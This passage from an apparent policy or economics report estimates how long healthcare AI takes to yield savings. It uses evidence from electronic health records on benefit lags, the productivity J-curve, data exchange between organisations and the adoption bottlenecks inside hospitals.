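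at the low end, and 10% × 0.53 × 0.25 = 1.3% at the high end. If adopters' bills also rise by 1.3%, as Agha found, that adds 0.5% to 0.7% to spending. The net saving is then between nothing and about 0.6%, or at most some $23 billion a year.

The deduction for billing is probably too large, because Agha studied only Medicare hospital patients and the calculation applies her figure to all health spending. Billing data from hospitals that use AI would be a better basis for the deduction, if a forecaster has them. But the calculation also ignores the delay between adoption and benefit, and accounting for it would lower the five-year figure further.

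The discount should also vary by organisation. An insurer that processes claims with AI keeps what it saves, so it can realise much more than a quarter of the potential savings, whereas a hospital that prevents an admission loses the payment. Better care needs its own forecast, in lives saved or complications avoided. A calculation of savings would have left out the 200 fewer deaths per 100,000 admissions, which may be the most valuable thing EHRs achieved in those hospitals.

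## Estimating the delay between adoption and benefit

The five-year estimate of AI's savings, at most 0.6% of health spending, is based on the assumption that every organisation starts saving on the day it adopts. Hospitals that bought EHRs usually spent more at first, and some were still spending more six years later. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the benefit lag, which is the time from an organisation's adoption to a measurable gain, and how many adopters ever achieve one.

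### Solow's paradox and co-invention

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. Some economists blamed errors in measuring computers and output. Others thought firms needed more time, and they turned out to be largely right. Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth slowed again. Researchers who followed individual firms found that computers raised productivity after a lag, mainly in firms that had also invested in workers' skills and changed who made which decisions.

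Economists call this extra work co-invention. After buying a technology, an organisation has to invent the procedures and adaptations that make it useful in its own setting. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) describes a large teaching hospital that set up its electronic records for its main site, a regional trauma centre. Physicians at the satellite campuses then had to click through many screens during routine visits while the patient waited. They also spent time cleaning up records, because nobody was responsible for updating them after an emergency. Better software would have solved only part of this, since the hospital also had to decide who would update the records.

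Planning ahead shortens co-invention but can't eliminate it. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, engineers can't test communications until all the wiring is in. Staff also discover many problems only once they start using the system.

### What EHRs did to operating costs

Dranove and colleagues tested this account on US hospitals from 1996 to 2009. (Dranove also worked on the HITECH subsidy study, with different co-authors.) They matched each hospital's software to the cost reports it filed with Medicare to track its operating cost per admission. Their main analyses cover 2,228 hospitals for basic systems and 3,306 for advanced ones. A basic system means a central store of clinical data, decision support or electronic order forms, which is a looser definition than ASTP's basic EHR. In an advanced system, physicians enter their own orders or write their notes electronically. By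 2009, 87% of the hospitals had a basic system and 31% had an advanced one.

The analysis uses hospital fixed effects to compare each hospital with itself before and after adoption, which removes permanent differences between hospitals, such as a costly location. It also controls for cost changes common to all hospitals in a given year and allows cost trends to differ by size, ownership, local income and other characteristics.

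| Time since adoption | Cost per admission, basic system | Cost per admission, advanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | +0.2% | +1.9% |
| 1 year | 0.0% | +2.6% |
| 2 years | +0.4% | +2.4% |
| 3 years | −0.1% | +1.6% |
| 4 years | −1.4% | +1.5% |
| 5 years | −1.6% | +1.5% |
| 6 years or more | −1.9% | −2.3% |

Only the first three figures for advanced systems are statistically distinguishable from zero. So on average, hospitals paid more for a few years, and then their costs gradually returned to about the starting level.

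That average combines two very different groups of hospitals, those in IT-intensive counties and those elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues called a county IT-intensive if it was in the top quarter of counties for the share of local firms in industries that make or heavily use information technology, such as finance and communications. About 42% of the hospitals were in such counties.

| System and location | First three years | After that |
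|---|---|---|
| Basic, IT-intensive county | −0.3% | −3.4% |
| Basic, elsewhere | +1.3% | +1.7% |
| Advanced, IT-intensive county | +1.2% | −2.2% |
| Advanced, elsewhere | +4.0% | +3.8% |

The 3.4% saving is statistically significant, but the 2.2% saving is only marginally so (p = 0.09). Outside the IT-intensive counties, the cost increases are clearly significant for advanced systems but not for basic ones. Hospitals there still had higher costs after six years, according to the published abstract of *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014).

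Part of the explanation is the local supply of people who understand both hospitals and software. In counties with many programmers working in hospitals, costs fell by 4.1% from the third year after basic adoption and by 2.0% after advanced adoption. Programmers in other industries made no measurable difference. Dranove and colleagues give the example of El Camino, a small community hospital that would normally have lagged but could hire skilled administrators because it was near Silicon Valley. Hospitals around Milwaukee had a similar advantage because Epic, headquartered less than 90 minutes away, gave them early and extensive support.

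A hospital's own experience mattered for a shorter time. Among about 1,200 hospitals with data on their earlier software, those with no clinical applications in 1996 saw costs rise by 5.3% in the first three years after adopting an advanced system. Each application a hospital already had reduced that rise by about one percentage point, but this advantage disappeared after three years. Dranove and colleagues suspect that inexperienced hospitals hired the expertise they lacked, which is easier than moving to a better labour market.

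Hospitals in IT-intensive counties may have had falling costs for some other reason, but costs in IT-intensive and other counties followed similar paths before adoption and separated only afterwards. The team also used instruments, which are factors that affect whether a hospital adopts but should not otherwise affect its costs. The instruments were adoption by hospitals in the same chain but in other markets, adoption by members of the same alliance, and distance to the nearest EHR vendor. The results pointed in the same direction but were at best weakly significant. For basic systems, the estimated gap between the two kinds of county was more than seven times the main estimate, which is hard to believe. The instruments therefore offer some support for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

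### One hospital's running total

The average hospital in the sample spent $61 million a year. Suppose such a hospital adopts an advanced system, treats the same number of patients as before, and follows the average path for its type of county. In a favourable location, its annual costs rise by 1.18%, or about $0.7 million, in each of the first three years, and from the fourth year it saves $1.3 million a year. In an unfavourable location, its annual costs rise by 4.03%, or about $2.5 million, in each of the first three years, and from the fourth year it still pays an extra $2.3 million a year.

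| Year | Favourable: extra cost that year | Favourable: running total | Unfavourable: extra cost that year | Unfavourable: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.7m | $0.7m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| 2 | $0.7m | $1.4m | $2.5m | $4.9m |
| 3 | $0.7m | $2.2m | $2.5m | $7.4m |
| 4 | −$1.3m | $0.8m | $2.3m | $9.7m |
| 5 | −$1.3m | −$0.5m | $2.3m | $12.0m |
| 6 | −$1.3m | −$1.8m | $2.3m | $14.4m |

The favourable hospital breaks even in the fifth year, about four years and eight months after adoption. The unfavourable hospital does not break even within the period the data cover. Discounting future savings at 5% a year doesn't change the favourable hospital's break-even year. If the saving is half as large, the favourable hospital breaks even in the seventh year. The 2.2% estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no saving at all. With a basic system, the favourable hospital has almost no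 early loss to recover.

These totals already include the cost of the software, because operating costs include depreciation. Dranove and colleagues estimate from Congressional Budget Office figures that an EHR accounts for about 1% of a provider's costs when the purchase is spread over ten years. Advanced systems in unfavourable places raised costs by about 4%, so most of the increase was probably staff time and disruption. The true cost was higher, because the cost reports leave out most physicians' pay and therefore most of the time physicians lost.

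The favourable result also depends on counting cost per admission. When the team used total operating costs instead, hospitals in IT-intensive counties were still spending about 1.5% more three years after adopting an advanced system. An insurer or government that pays for all the admissions would care more about the total.

In the favourable case, the lag is about three years if benefit means a lower annual cost and nearly five if it means recovering the money spent. An average lag can't be calculated for all hospitals, because some never benefit. If each hospital had followed the average path for its type of county, the median hospital would have saved nothing after six years, since 58% of hospitals were outside the IT-intensive counties. Forecasters should therefore estimate the share of adopters that have benefited by a given year.

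This lowers the five-year estimate of AI's savings, which counted the 40% to 53% of organisations that will have adopted by then. Only 18% to 26% will have had the technology for at least three years. Using these lower shares in the same formula cuts the gross saving from 0.5–1.3% of health spending to 0.2–0.65%. If adopters' bills also rise as Agha found, the net saving is zero or slightly negative. These estimates may be too low, because the assumption that adopters realise a quarter of the potential savings partly reflects results from hospitals' early years with the software.

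Other studies of health IT are consistent with a lag of several years, though they measure different things. Dranove and colleagues cite work by Ron Borzekowski in which hospitals with the most automated systems of 1987 to 1994 saved up to 5% within five years, while costs rose at hospitals with less automated systems. They also cite a study of California hospitals from 1998 to 2007 in which nursing hours per patient day rose by 15% to 26% and costs per discharge rose by 6% to 10% in medical and surgical units. Lin and colleagues found a delayed fall in deaths after hospitals added EHR functions, which is also consistent with a lag. Hitt and Tambe found larger gains in nursing homes where staff had collaborative work practices, so organisation affects the size of the benefit as well as its timing.

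### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) uses the account of co-invention to correct official statistics. It covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. A company that adopts one spends money and staff time on training, new procedures and software. These are assets because they will raise output for years, but hardly any appear on a balance sheet. Economists call them intangible capital.

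Statisticians therefore see a company using the same inputs and producing less, and record a fall in productivity. Years later, the unrecorded assets help the company produce more, and the statisticians credit this to productivity growth. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J. In its simple form, the formula is

measured growth − true growth = (*s*_K × *g*_K) − (*s*_I × *g*_I)

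Here *s*_K is the share of output that the existing stock of intangible capital earns, and *g*_K is the growth rate of that stock. *s*_I is new intangible investment as a share of output, and *g*_I is the growth rate of that investment.

Suppose that early in a technology's spread, intangible investment is 2% of output and growing by 30% a year, while the existing stock of intangibles earns 1% of output and grows by 10%. The error in measured productivity growth is (0.01 × 0.10) − (0.02 × 0.30) = −0.005, so official figures understate growth by half a percentage point. Some years later, the stock earns 5% of output and still grows by 10%, while investment has settled at 3% of output and grows by 5%. The error is now (0.05 × 0.10) − (0.03 × 0.05) = +0.0035, so the figures overstate growth by about a third of a percentage point. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the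 same rate.

Since nobody records intangible investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. They found, for example, that an extra dollar of research capital was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of extra market value, depending on the controls, and treated the excess over a dollar as evidence of hidden assets and the cost of adjusting to change. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, so a share-price bubble would be mistaken for investment in reorganisation. After adjusting for intangibles tied to software and computer hardware, they estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017, compared with 11.3% above it at the end of 2004.

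Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could already explain slow growth. US growth in 2010 to 2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year lower than in 2000 to 2007, a gap equal to $107 billion of 2017 output. Measured corporate investment in AI in 2016 was $26 billion to $39 billion, so firms would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment per measured dollar to account for the gap. The researchers considered that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, and in a revised abstract they call the effect of AI "small but growing".

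The J-curve is easy to misuse because anyone can describe a disappointing result as the bottom of the curve. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) cautions that weak early performance does not by itself imply later gains. Hospitals outside the IT-intensive counties, for example, had six years of higher costs without a recovery. Anyone who forecasts a J-curve should name the complementary investment under way and a date by which the gain should appear.

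### Evidence of a J-curve for AI

The best evidence comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys, conducted with the Census Bureau, of manufacturers' AI use in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The AI was mostly predictive, such as machine vision for quality control or software that schedules maintenance. About 23% of plants used any of it by 2021.

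The researchers estimated the early productivity loss in three ways. First, they combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and compared plants similar in size, industry, management, equipment and other software. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. Second, they compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 in a separate panel of about 55,000 firms, and found a loss of around 2%. Third, they used as an instrument whether the plant's manager had reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, which gave a loss of 44%. McElheran and colleagues regard the 44% as applying only to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample, who tended to have less digital data than other plants. The smaller figures are therefore better for forecasting the loss at a typical adopter. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang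 and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity did not predict AI use, so weaker plants were no more likely to adopt it.

Much of the loss was real disruption, so accounting error alone cannot explain it. Adopting plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as having front-line workers review performance figures.

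Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. This is the rising part of the J-curve, but it overstates what a new adopter should expect because it excludes firms that failed. The surveys also did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so McElheran and colleagues cannot say when the gains overtook the losses. Their results support the shape of the curve but do not give an estimate of the delay between adoption and benefit.

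Studies of generative AI have not measured this delay either. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a J-curve among US banks, whose return on assets went from about 0.10 percentage points below that of comparable banks to 0.30 above in the quarter when they first mentioned generative AI in their regulatory filings. If the banks adopted AI that quarter, the gain came too soon for them to have reorganised their work. They may have mentioned AI only after months of preparation, or been keener to mention it when business was going well. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) puts most of the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and the benefits over 24 to 42 months, but these periods are assumed in a model rather than measured.

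*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small and that the recent pickup in growth probably began before generative AI spread. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising quickly in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink. Both patterns are consistent with an economy near the bottom of a J-curve, but also with a technology that helps a few industries a lot and the rest very little.

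### Can AI supply its own complements?

An EHR could not write the interface that linked it to the laboratory, train a nurse or answer a physician's question at night. AI can do some of each, so it may provide much of the complementary investment that buyers of earlier technologies had to make themselves. This objection is serious because hospital costs fell where many people understood hospital software, and AI could make a version of that expertise available in every county. In the worked example, moving a hospital from the unfavourable path to the favourable one saves about $5.2 million over the first three years and $3.6 million a year after that.

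But the same evidence limits how much this would shorten the delay. Even hospitals in the favourable counties, with expertise nearby, had higher costs for three years after adopting an advanced system. Having ordinary programmers nearby in other industries did not help, which suggests that the scarce skill was knowing how to fit software to clinical work. The factories lost productivity partly because they dropped good management routines, a problem that cheaper code does not address.

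Software companies offer a more direct test, because AI can produce what they make, which is code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and AI agents raised coding productivity, but output and employment rose by less than the gain in coding would imply. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) interprets this kind of pattern as the bottom of a J-curve, when firms still lack good specifications and ways to check the code. That is a reasonable guess, but it too should specify when the benefits will appear.

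AI can also review code, so this bottleneck may not last. Firms would still have to decide which changes can be released without human review and who is responsible for mistakes, and those decisions are co-invention too. For now, a forecaster who accepts the objection could put more adopters on the favourable path while keeping its three-year lag. Shortening the lag would require separate evidence, such as firms whose output catches up with their coding gains within a year or two of adopting agents.

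## Data that must pass between organisations

A hospital can train its own nurses and rewrite its own procedures, but some of the expected benefits of EHRs, such as not repeating a scan that another hospital did last week, need data from organisations it doesn't control. RAND's 2005 savings estimate assumed that organisations would share this data. Some uses of AI also need data from other organisations, so a forecaster has to consider how many will be ready to share it at the same time.

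### One patient, two hospitals

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia recovers and moves near her daughter. Two months later she arrives, feverish and confused, at a hospital that has never treated her. The doctors want to know her allergies, her medicines and what her last X-ray showed.

Their software first has to match her to the right record. The United States has no national patient number, so the software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and her address has just changed. The software may find nothing if it requires a close match, or bring up another woman's allergies if it accepts a loose one.

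The first hospital then needs permission to release the record. Some states have privacy laws stricter than the federal one, HIPAA, and these also slowed EHR adoption. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 partly to help providers share data, but Bronsoler and colleagues describe concerns that organisations cite it as a reason not to share with competitors.

Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026), in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, report that 75% of hospitals sent patient information through national networks in 2025, up from 35% in 2018. But 73% still used mail or fax, about the same as in 2018, so hospitals added the networks without giving up the older methods.

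The record also has to arrive in a format the new hospital's software can process. If an allergy appears only on a scanned page, a physician can read it, but the software can't check an antibiotic against it. In a 2024 survey of mental health and addiction treatment facilities, 56% had EHRs that could not take in outside information without manual entry.

Even a well-formatted entry can be ambiguous. "Penicillin allergy" may refer to a childhood rash or a life-threatening reaction. An empty allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

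Finally, the physician has to see the information while she is choosing the antibiotic, without clicking through to a separate window. In a 2024 survey, only 13% of family physicians said that outside information on medicines often arrived automatically, was easy to find and was easy to reconcile with their own list.

If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

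### How much data moves, and who uses it

The federal health-IT office (ASTP/ONC) tracks four kinds of exchange between hospitals and providers outside their own systems. The figures come from its *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026).

| Activity | What the hospital does | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Sends care summaries electronically | 78% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
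| Receive | Gets care summaries electronically | 56% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Find | Searches outside sources for a patient's data | 48% | 65% | 85% | 94% |
| Integrate | Takes summaries into its EHR without manual entry | 40% | 62% | 79% | 79% |
| All four | | 23% | 46% | 70% | 76% |

These figures include hospitals that exchange data only sometimes. *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test to the 2023 survey, which lowers the share doing all four from 70% to 43%. The stricter share was 53% for hospitals in a larger system and 22% for independent ones.

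Clinicians' use of outside information lags further behind. In 2023, 71% of hospitals routinely had the outside information their clinicians needed, but only 42% said their clinicians often used it. The 42% is a share of hospitals, although the brief sometimes gives it as a share of clinicians. Among the 43% of hospitals that routinely did all four kinds of exchange, 70% reported frequent use, so about 30% of all hospitals (0.43 × 0.70) had both routine exchange and frequent use.

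Data exchange also depends on the type of provider a hospital is dealing with. In 2023, only about one hospital in six sent care summaries to most of the nursing homes, rehabilitation centres and behavioural health providers it worked with, and 8% received summaries from most of them. HITECH had excluded these providers from its payments. By 2025, most hospitals could exchange data with most of the outside hospitals and outpatient clinics they wanted to reach.

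### Who gains when data stays put

Some of these failures are technical, such as a changed address or a missing interface. Others persist because somebody benefits from them. A dominant EHR vendor profits if its system is hard to combine with a rival's, since a hospital that wants to change vendors then has to rebuild its connections. A hospital may also keep patients because their records are hard to move. Bronsoler and colleagues point out that competition could push hospitals towards better technology that attracts patients or towards poor data exchange that stops them leaving.

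Information blocking means practices by a vendor or provider that unreasonably hinder access to health data or its exchange. It is hard to distinguish from bad engineering from outside, because either could make an interface slow. Hospital surveys don't resolve which is responsible. Patel and colleagues list seven barriers, including poor formatting, patient matching, custom interfaces and partners that don't send data. Fewer hospitals rated each barrier as major in 2025 than in 2023, but 39% still rated the most common one as major.

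Connecting the software seems to have saved almost no work on prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. Among family physicians who could often complete the request inside their EHR, 61% reported that it took substantial effort, compared with 63% of those who could not. The effort probably remained because the insurers' requirements stayed the same. Alternatively, the practices with the most requests may have been the first to get the feature, which could hide a saving.

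In the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), one organisation owns both the hospitals that send records and those that receive them. It runs them on a government budget, so no VA hospital profits by holding on to a patient's record, and Bronsoler and colleagues note that observers often praise how well its units share data. VA facilities also search more often for records from outside. In the 2024 survey of mental health and addiction facilities, 52% of those run by the VA did so almost every day, compared with 29% overall. Single ownership is not enough, though, as England's failed programme showed.

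The same review describes evidence that patients can die because a hospital lacks their records. Researchers compared emergency patients whose hospital depended largely on which ambulance company picked them up. Patients taken to VA hospitals were more likely to survive. Outside the VA, patients taken to their usual hospital did better than those taken somewhere new, but only after HITECH. If familiar staff explained the difference, it should have existed before HITECH too, so the electronic record is a plausible cause. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

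### From a ban to its enforcement

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Information blocking is, roughly, any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or a regulatory exception allows it. Software developers, exchanges and networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2025). Hospitals and physicians instead face cuts to their federal payments, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

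ONC wrote the first detailed rules in 2020, and the blocking rules took effect in April 2021. ONC also required certified EHRs to offer an interface built on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a record into labelled pieces, such as one allergy or one prescription, so another program can request only the piece it needs. The interface must provide a minimum list of data, which grew from 52 items in its first version to 94 in the version required from January 2026.

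Most hospitals had a FHIR interface before the rule. The share was 84% in 2019 and 93% in 2024. The standard helps mainly with the format of data and partly with its meaning. It doesn't determine whether a hospital may release a record or ensure that a physician reads it.

Under the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), an organisation that joins one participating network can request records from members of the others under a common set of rules. TEFCA went live in December 2023 and had carried nearly 500 million records by February 2026, 50 times as many as in January 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *500M records exchanged through TEFCA, federal health IT office boasts* (2026). Olsen's *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (2026) reports that by June the total was about one billion and ONC had hired a contractor to oversee the rules. These totals count records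 sent, whether or not a clinician opened them. In 2025, 43% of hospitals took part and another 37% planned to.

Enforcement came much later. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) counts 1,792 possible claims between April 2021 and spring 2026. Of these, 1,407 named a healthcare provider and 293 a developer of certified software. Patients submitted more than half of the claims, and they deal with hospitals rather than software companies, so these counts don't show that providers do most of the blocking. ONC has also not tested the allegations.

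In February 2026 the head of ONC, Thomas Keane, said that nobody had taken enforcement action since the Cures Act passed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). He announced that the office had begun sending notices to developers, which Healthcare Dive called the first potential enforcement in nearly a decade. The notices raise concerns about slow or unreliable interfaces and possible information blocking. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), points out that they are not fines. However, a developer found to have blocked information could lose its certification.

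The rules are still changing. In December 2025 HHS, the health department, proposed a rule known as HTI-5 that would cut certification requirements and revise the information-blocking rules. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, the revisions included limits on some of the exceptions that let an organisation decline a request or answer it in a different manner. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it cuts certification requirements, which is projected to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs, but postpones the information-blocking proposals. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes the lighter certification programme as a foundation for new FHIR requirements.

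Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports that fewer companies may be impeding the flow of data, though some may be doing so often.

Courts are dealing with the opposite problem, the release of records to people who should not have them. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists a lawsuit by Epic, the EHR vendor, against a health information network over alleged misuse of medical records. It also reports that GuardDog Telehealth admitted improper record sharing in an Epic court case. Such cases give cautious hospitals a reason to refuse requests, and give vendors that prefer to keep data in their own systems a respectable argument for doing so. The terms vendors set for outside AI agents raise the same question of whether a restriction protects patients or the vendor.

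HITECH's payments began two years after Congress passed the law, but the first enforcement notices under the Cures Act came almost ten years after it passed. A forecaster who expects legislation to open up data should therefore date the effect from the law's enforcement rather than from its passage.

### Joint readiness

When a benefit needs several organisations, the chance that all of them are ready is usually much lower than the chance that any one is. For three organisations whose readiness is unrelated,

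joint readiness = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

If an exchange of data depends on three organisations, and each has a 70% chance of being ready independently of the others, all three will be ready in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. A forecaster who assumes that 70% of patients benefit because 70% of hospitals have the technology would overestimate the share who benefit by about a factor of two.

Readiness is rarely independent, however, because hospitals and clinics in the same area often share a vendor or a regional network. Suppose half of all patients live where each organisation has a 90% chance of being ready and half live where the chance is 50%. The average is still 70%, but the chance that all three organisations are ready is (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2 = 43%. It would reach 70% if ready organisations always dealt with each other, and could fall to 10% if they were systematically paired with unready ones.

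The hospital figures show how much correlation can matter. If the four activities were independent, multiplying their 2014 rates (78%, 56%, 48% and 40%) would give 8% of hospitals doing all four, but 23% did. For 2025 the product is 66% and the actual figure 76%. Four abilities of the same hospital are probably more closely correlated than the readiness of a hospital, an insurer and a nursing home. Joint readiness can never exceed that of the least ready party, which for many patients will be the nursing home.

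The benefit also comes later when several organisations must all be ready. If three organisations become ready independently, each needs an 89% chance of being ready before there is a 70% chance that all three are. If each organisation's chance rises from 70% by five percentage points a year, reaching 89% takes almost four more years.

Many uses of AI avoid this delay because they need only one organisation's data.

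| Use of AI | Who has to be ready | Joint readiness at 70% each, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a note from a consultation | The hospital or practice | 70% |
| Warning that an inpatient is getting worse | The hospital | 70% |
| Proposing billing codes | The hospital | 70% |
| Handling prior authorisation from request to decision | Provider and insurer | 49% |
| Checking medicines after a patient changes hospital | Old hospital and new hospital | 49% |
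| Coordinating care after discharge to a nursing home | Hospital, nursing home and family physician | 34% |

Uses that stay within one organisation should therefore spread first. They also suit the EHR vendors, who already hold the data. Patel and colleagues report that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their EHR vendor. AI for prior authorisation may spread faster than the table suggests, because an ONC rule that took effect in October 2025 adopted standards for exchanging the necessary data with insurers.

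### What language models change

A language model can read a faxed discharge letter, pick out the medicines and put them into the right fields of an EHR. If it can do that for any document, hospitals may no longer need to agree on a format, which would remove one reason that exchange is slow.

The argument is strong for format and fairly strong for meaning. A model can often tell from the surrounding notes whether "penicillin allergy" refers to a rash, though it can't recover details that nobody asked the patient about. It can also summarise a long outside record for a busy physician. But a misread dose may be more dangerous than a missing one, so someone has to decide which extracted data need checking.

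Better models help less with matching patients' records, getting permission to share them and having a route to send them. A model can compare names and addresses better than older software, but when two women share a name and a birth date and one has just moved, neither record may contain the information needed to tell them apart. A better model also doesn't entitle a hospital to a record that another hospital declines to send, and vendors that gain from high switching costs still have a reason to make records hard to transfer.

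In the six-step calculation, if a language model makes the format and meaning steps work every time and the other four still work 90% of the time, the chain succeeds in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases, up from 53%. If format and meaning had each worked only 60% of the time before, the improvement would be much larger, from 24% to 66%. In both cases, the other four steps limit success to 66%. Better models could raise that limit indirectly, because an organisation that can easily convert any file has a weaker excuse for saying that a request is technically infeasible.

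The share of hospitals that integrate outside data without manual entry has stayed at 78% or 79% since 2022, while the share that can find outside data rose from 85% to 94%. If language models are solving the format problem, the share that integrates it should start to catch up in the next surveys.

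## Bottlenecks inside the hospital

A tool that drafts a clinical note or flags an urgent scan needs no data from other organisations, so it avoids most of the delays that hold up the exchange of records. Its adoption can still stall inside the hospital that bought it. The hospital has to approve the tool, connect it to its other software and train the staff. The tool often changes who does what, and staff have to accept the change. Once the tool is in use, someone has to watch for errors and take responsibility for them.

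### Approval and integration

In July 2023 England's National Health Service launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of its 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, which chose the software. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and planning documents.

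The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the AI in December. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, and the first sites in the whole programme started in May 2024. By November 2024 the AI was running in 24 of the 66 trusts, and by June 2025 in 43. That left 23 trusts, or 35%, without it a year and a half after the planned start. If trusts joined at a steady pace between those two counts, half had it by around March 2025, about 20 months after the launch.

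Buying the software caused the first delays. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some selection panel members doubted they could tell the products apart. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or raised legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some trusts did their own contracting.

Each trust then ran its own safety and data-protection checks. Many would not process a form in another trust's format, and some committees met so rarely that projects had to wait for approval. Trusts also stored their scans in different systems, so engineers often had to connect the same AI product separately at each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common system, which delayed the AI but could make the next tool easier to install.

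Two networks stayed out of the study, one because it was struggling, so the findings may understate the difficulties. But AI reached 65% of the funded trusts in under two years, while the share of US hospitals with a basic EHR rose by about 29 percentage points in the first two years of HITECH payments. A narrow tool that plugs into existing software can spread faster than a record system, even when its rollout runs months late.

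### Training and new roles

KLAS, a firm that surveys users of health software, studied AI use at 12 organisations that run Epic's EHR. Fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who used AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in handling AI-generated content (Pennic, 2026, *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*). Some of the rest probably had training but thought it was poor. AI users also rated their EHR's effect on efficiency 7 percentage points higher than non-users did, though the keenest users of the EHR may have been the first to try AI.

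Satisfaction rose as clinicians adopted more tools, up to four, and then levelled off. A forecaster who estimates each AI product's benefit separately and adds them up will therefore probably overestimate the total.

Duke University's hospital needed more than training to introduce Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates which emergency patients are at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Repairing Innovation* (Royer 2020) summarises Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins's study of how the system was introduced. Sepsis Watch flags patients without explaining why. Duke assigned the alerts to its rapid-response nurses, who monitored them on an iPad and passed them on to the emergency physician.

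These nurses had not seen the patients, yet they were now raising possible diagnoses with physicians, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Some physicians did not consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the system limited their discretion. The nurses had to work out for themselves how to get physicians to follow up without annoying them. Elish and Watkins call this effort "repair work".

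Hospital managers thought that care for sepsis patients had improved dramatically. Elish and Watkins wondered whether this was due more to the nurses' reminders, which kept sepsis on physicians' minds, than to the alerts. If so, a hospital that buys the software without setting aside nurses to run it should expect less improvement. In the study that Bronsoler and colleagues cite, nurses soon worked around software they found unhelpful, but an adoption survey would still count their hospital as a user.

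### Staff consent

Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit health plan that also provides care, negotiated with its unions over its EHR. The agreement protected jobs and wages and paid for union representatives to sit on the teams that installed the system. Litwin (2010), in *Technological Change at Work*, studied the system's appointment-booking software at 16 outpatient clinics in the Portland, Oregon, region.

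Kaiser trained 15 to 20 support staff as "super-users" and released them from their normal jobs to teach colleagues and collect complaints. Support staff pointed out that the clinics could not switch one at a time, because patients used several departments and often several sites. So all the clinics switched together at the end of July 2005. Everyone had to train beforehand, partly in the evenings and at weekends. This was unpopular, and the super-users had to explain why it was necessary.

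Because every clinic got the same software on the same date, Litwin could test whether involving the staff made a difference. He combined about 43,000 patient survey responses with a staff survey on how much say and support they had been given. After the switch, patients' satisfaction with the time it took to book rose by 0.44 standard deviations. The improvement was more than 50% greater in clinics where staff involvement was one standard deviation above average.

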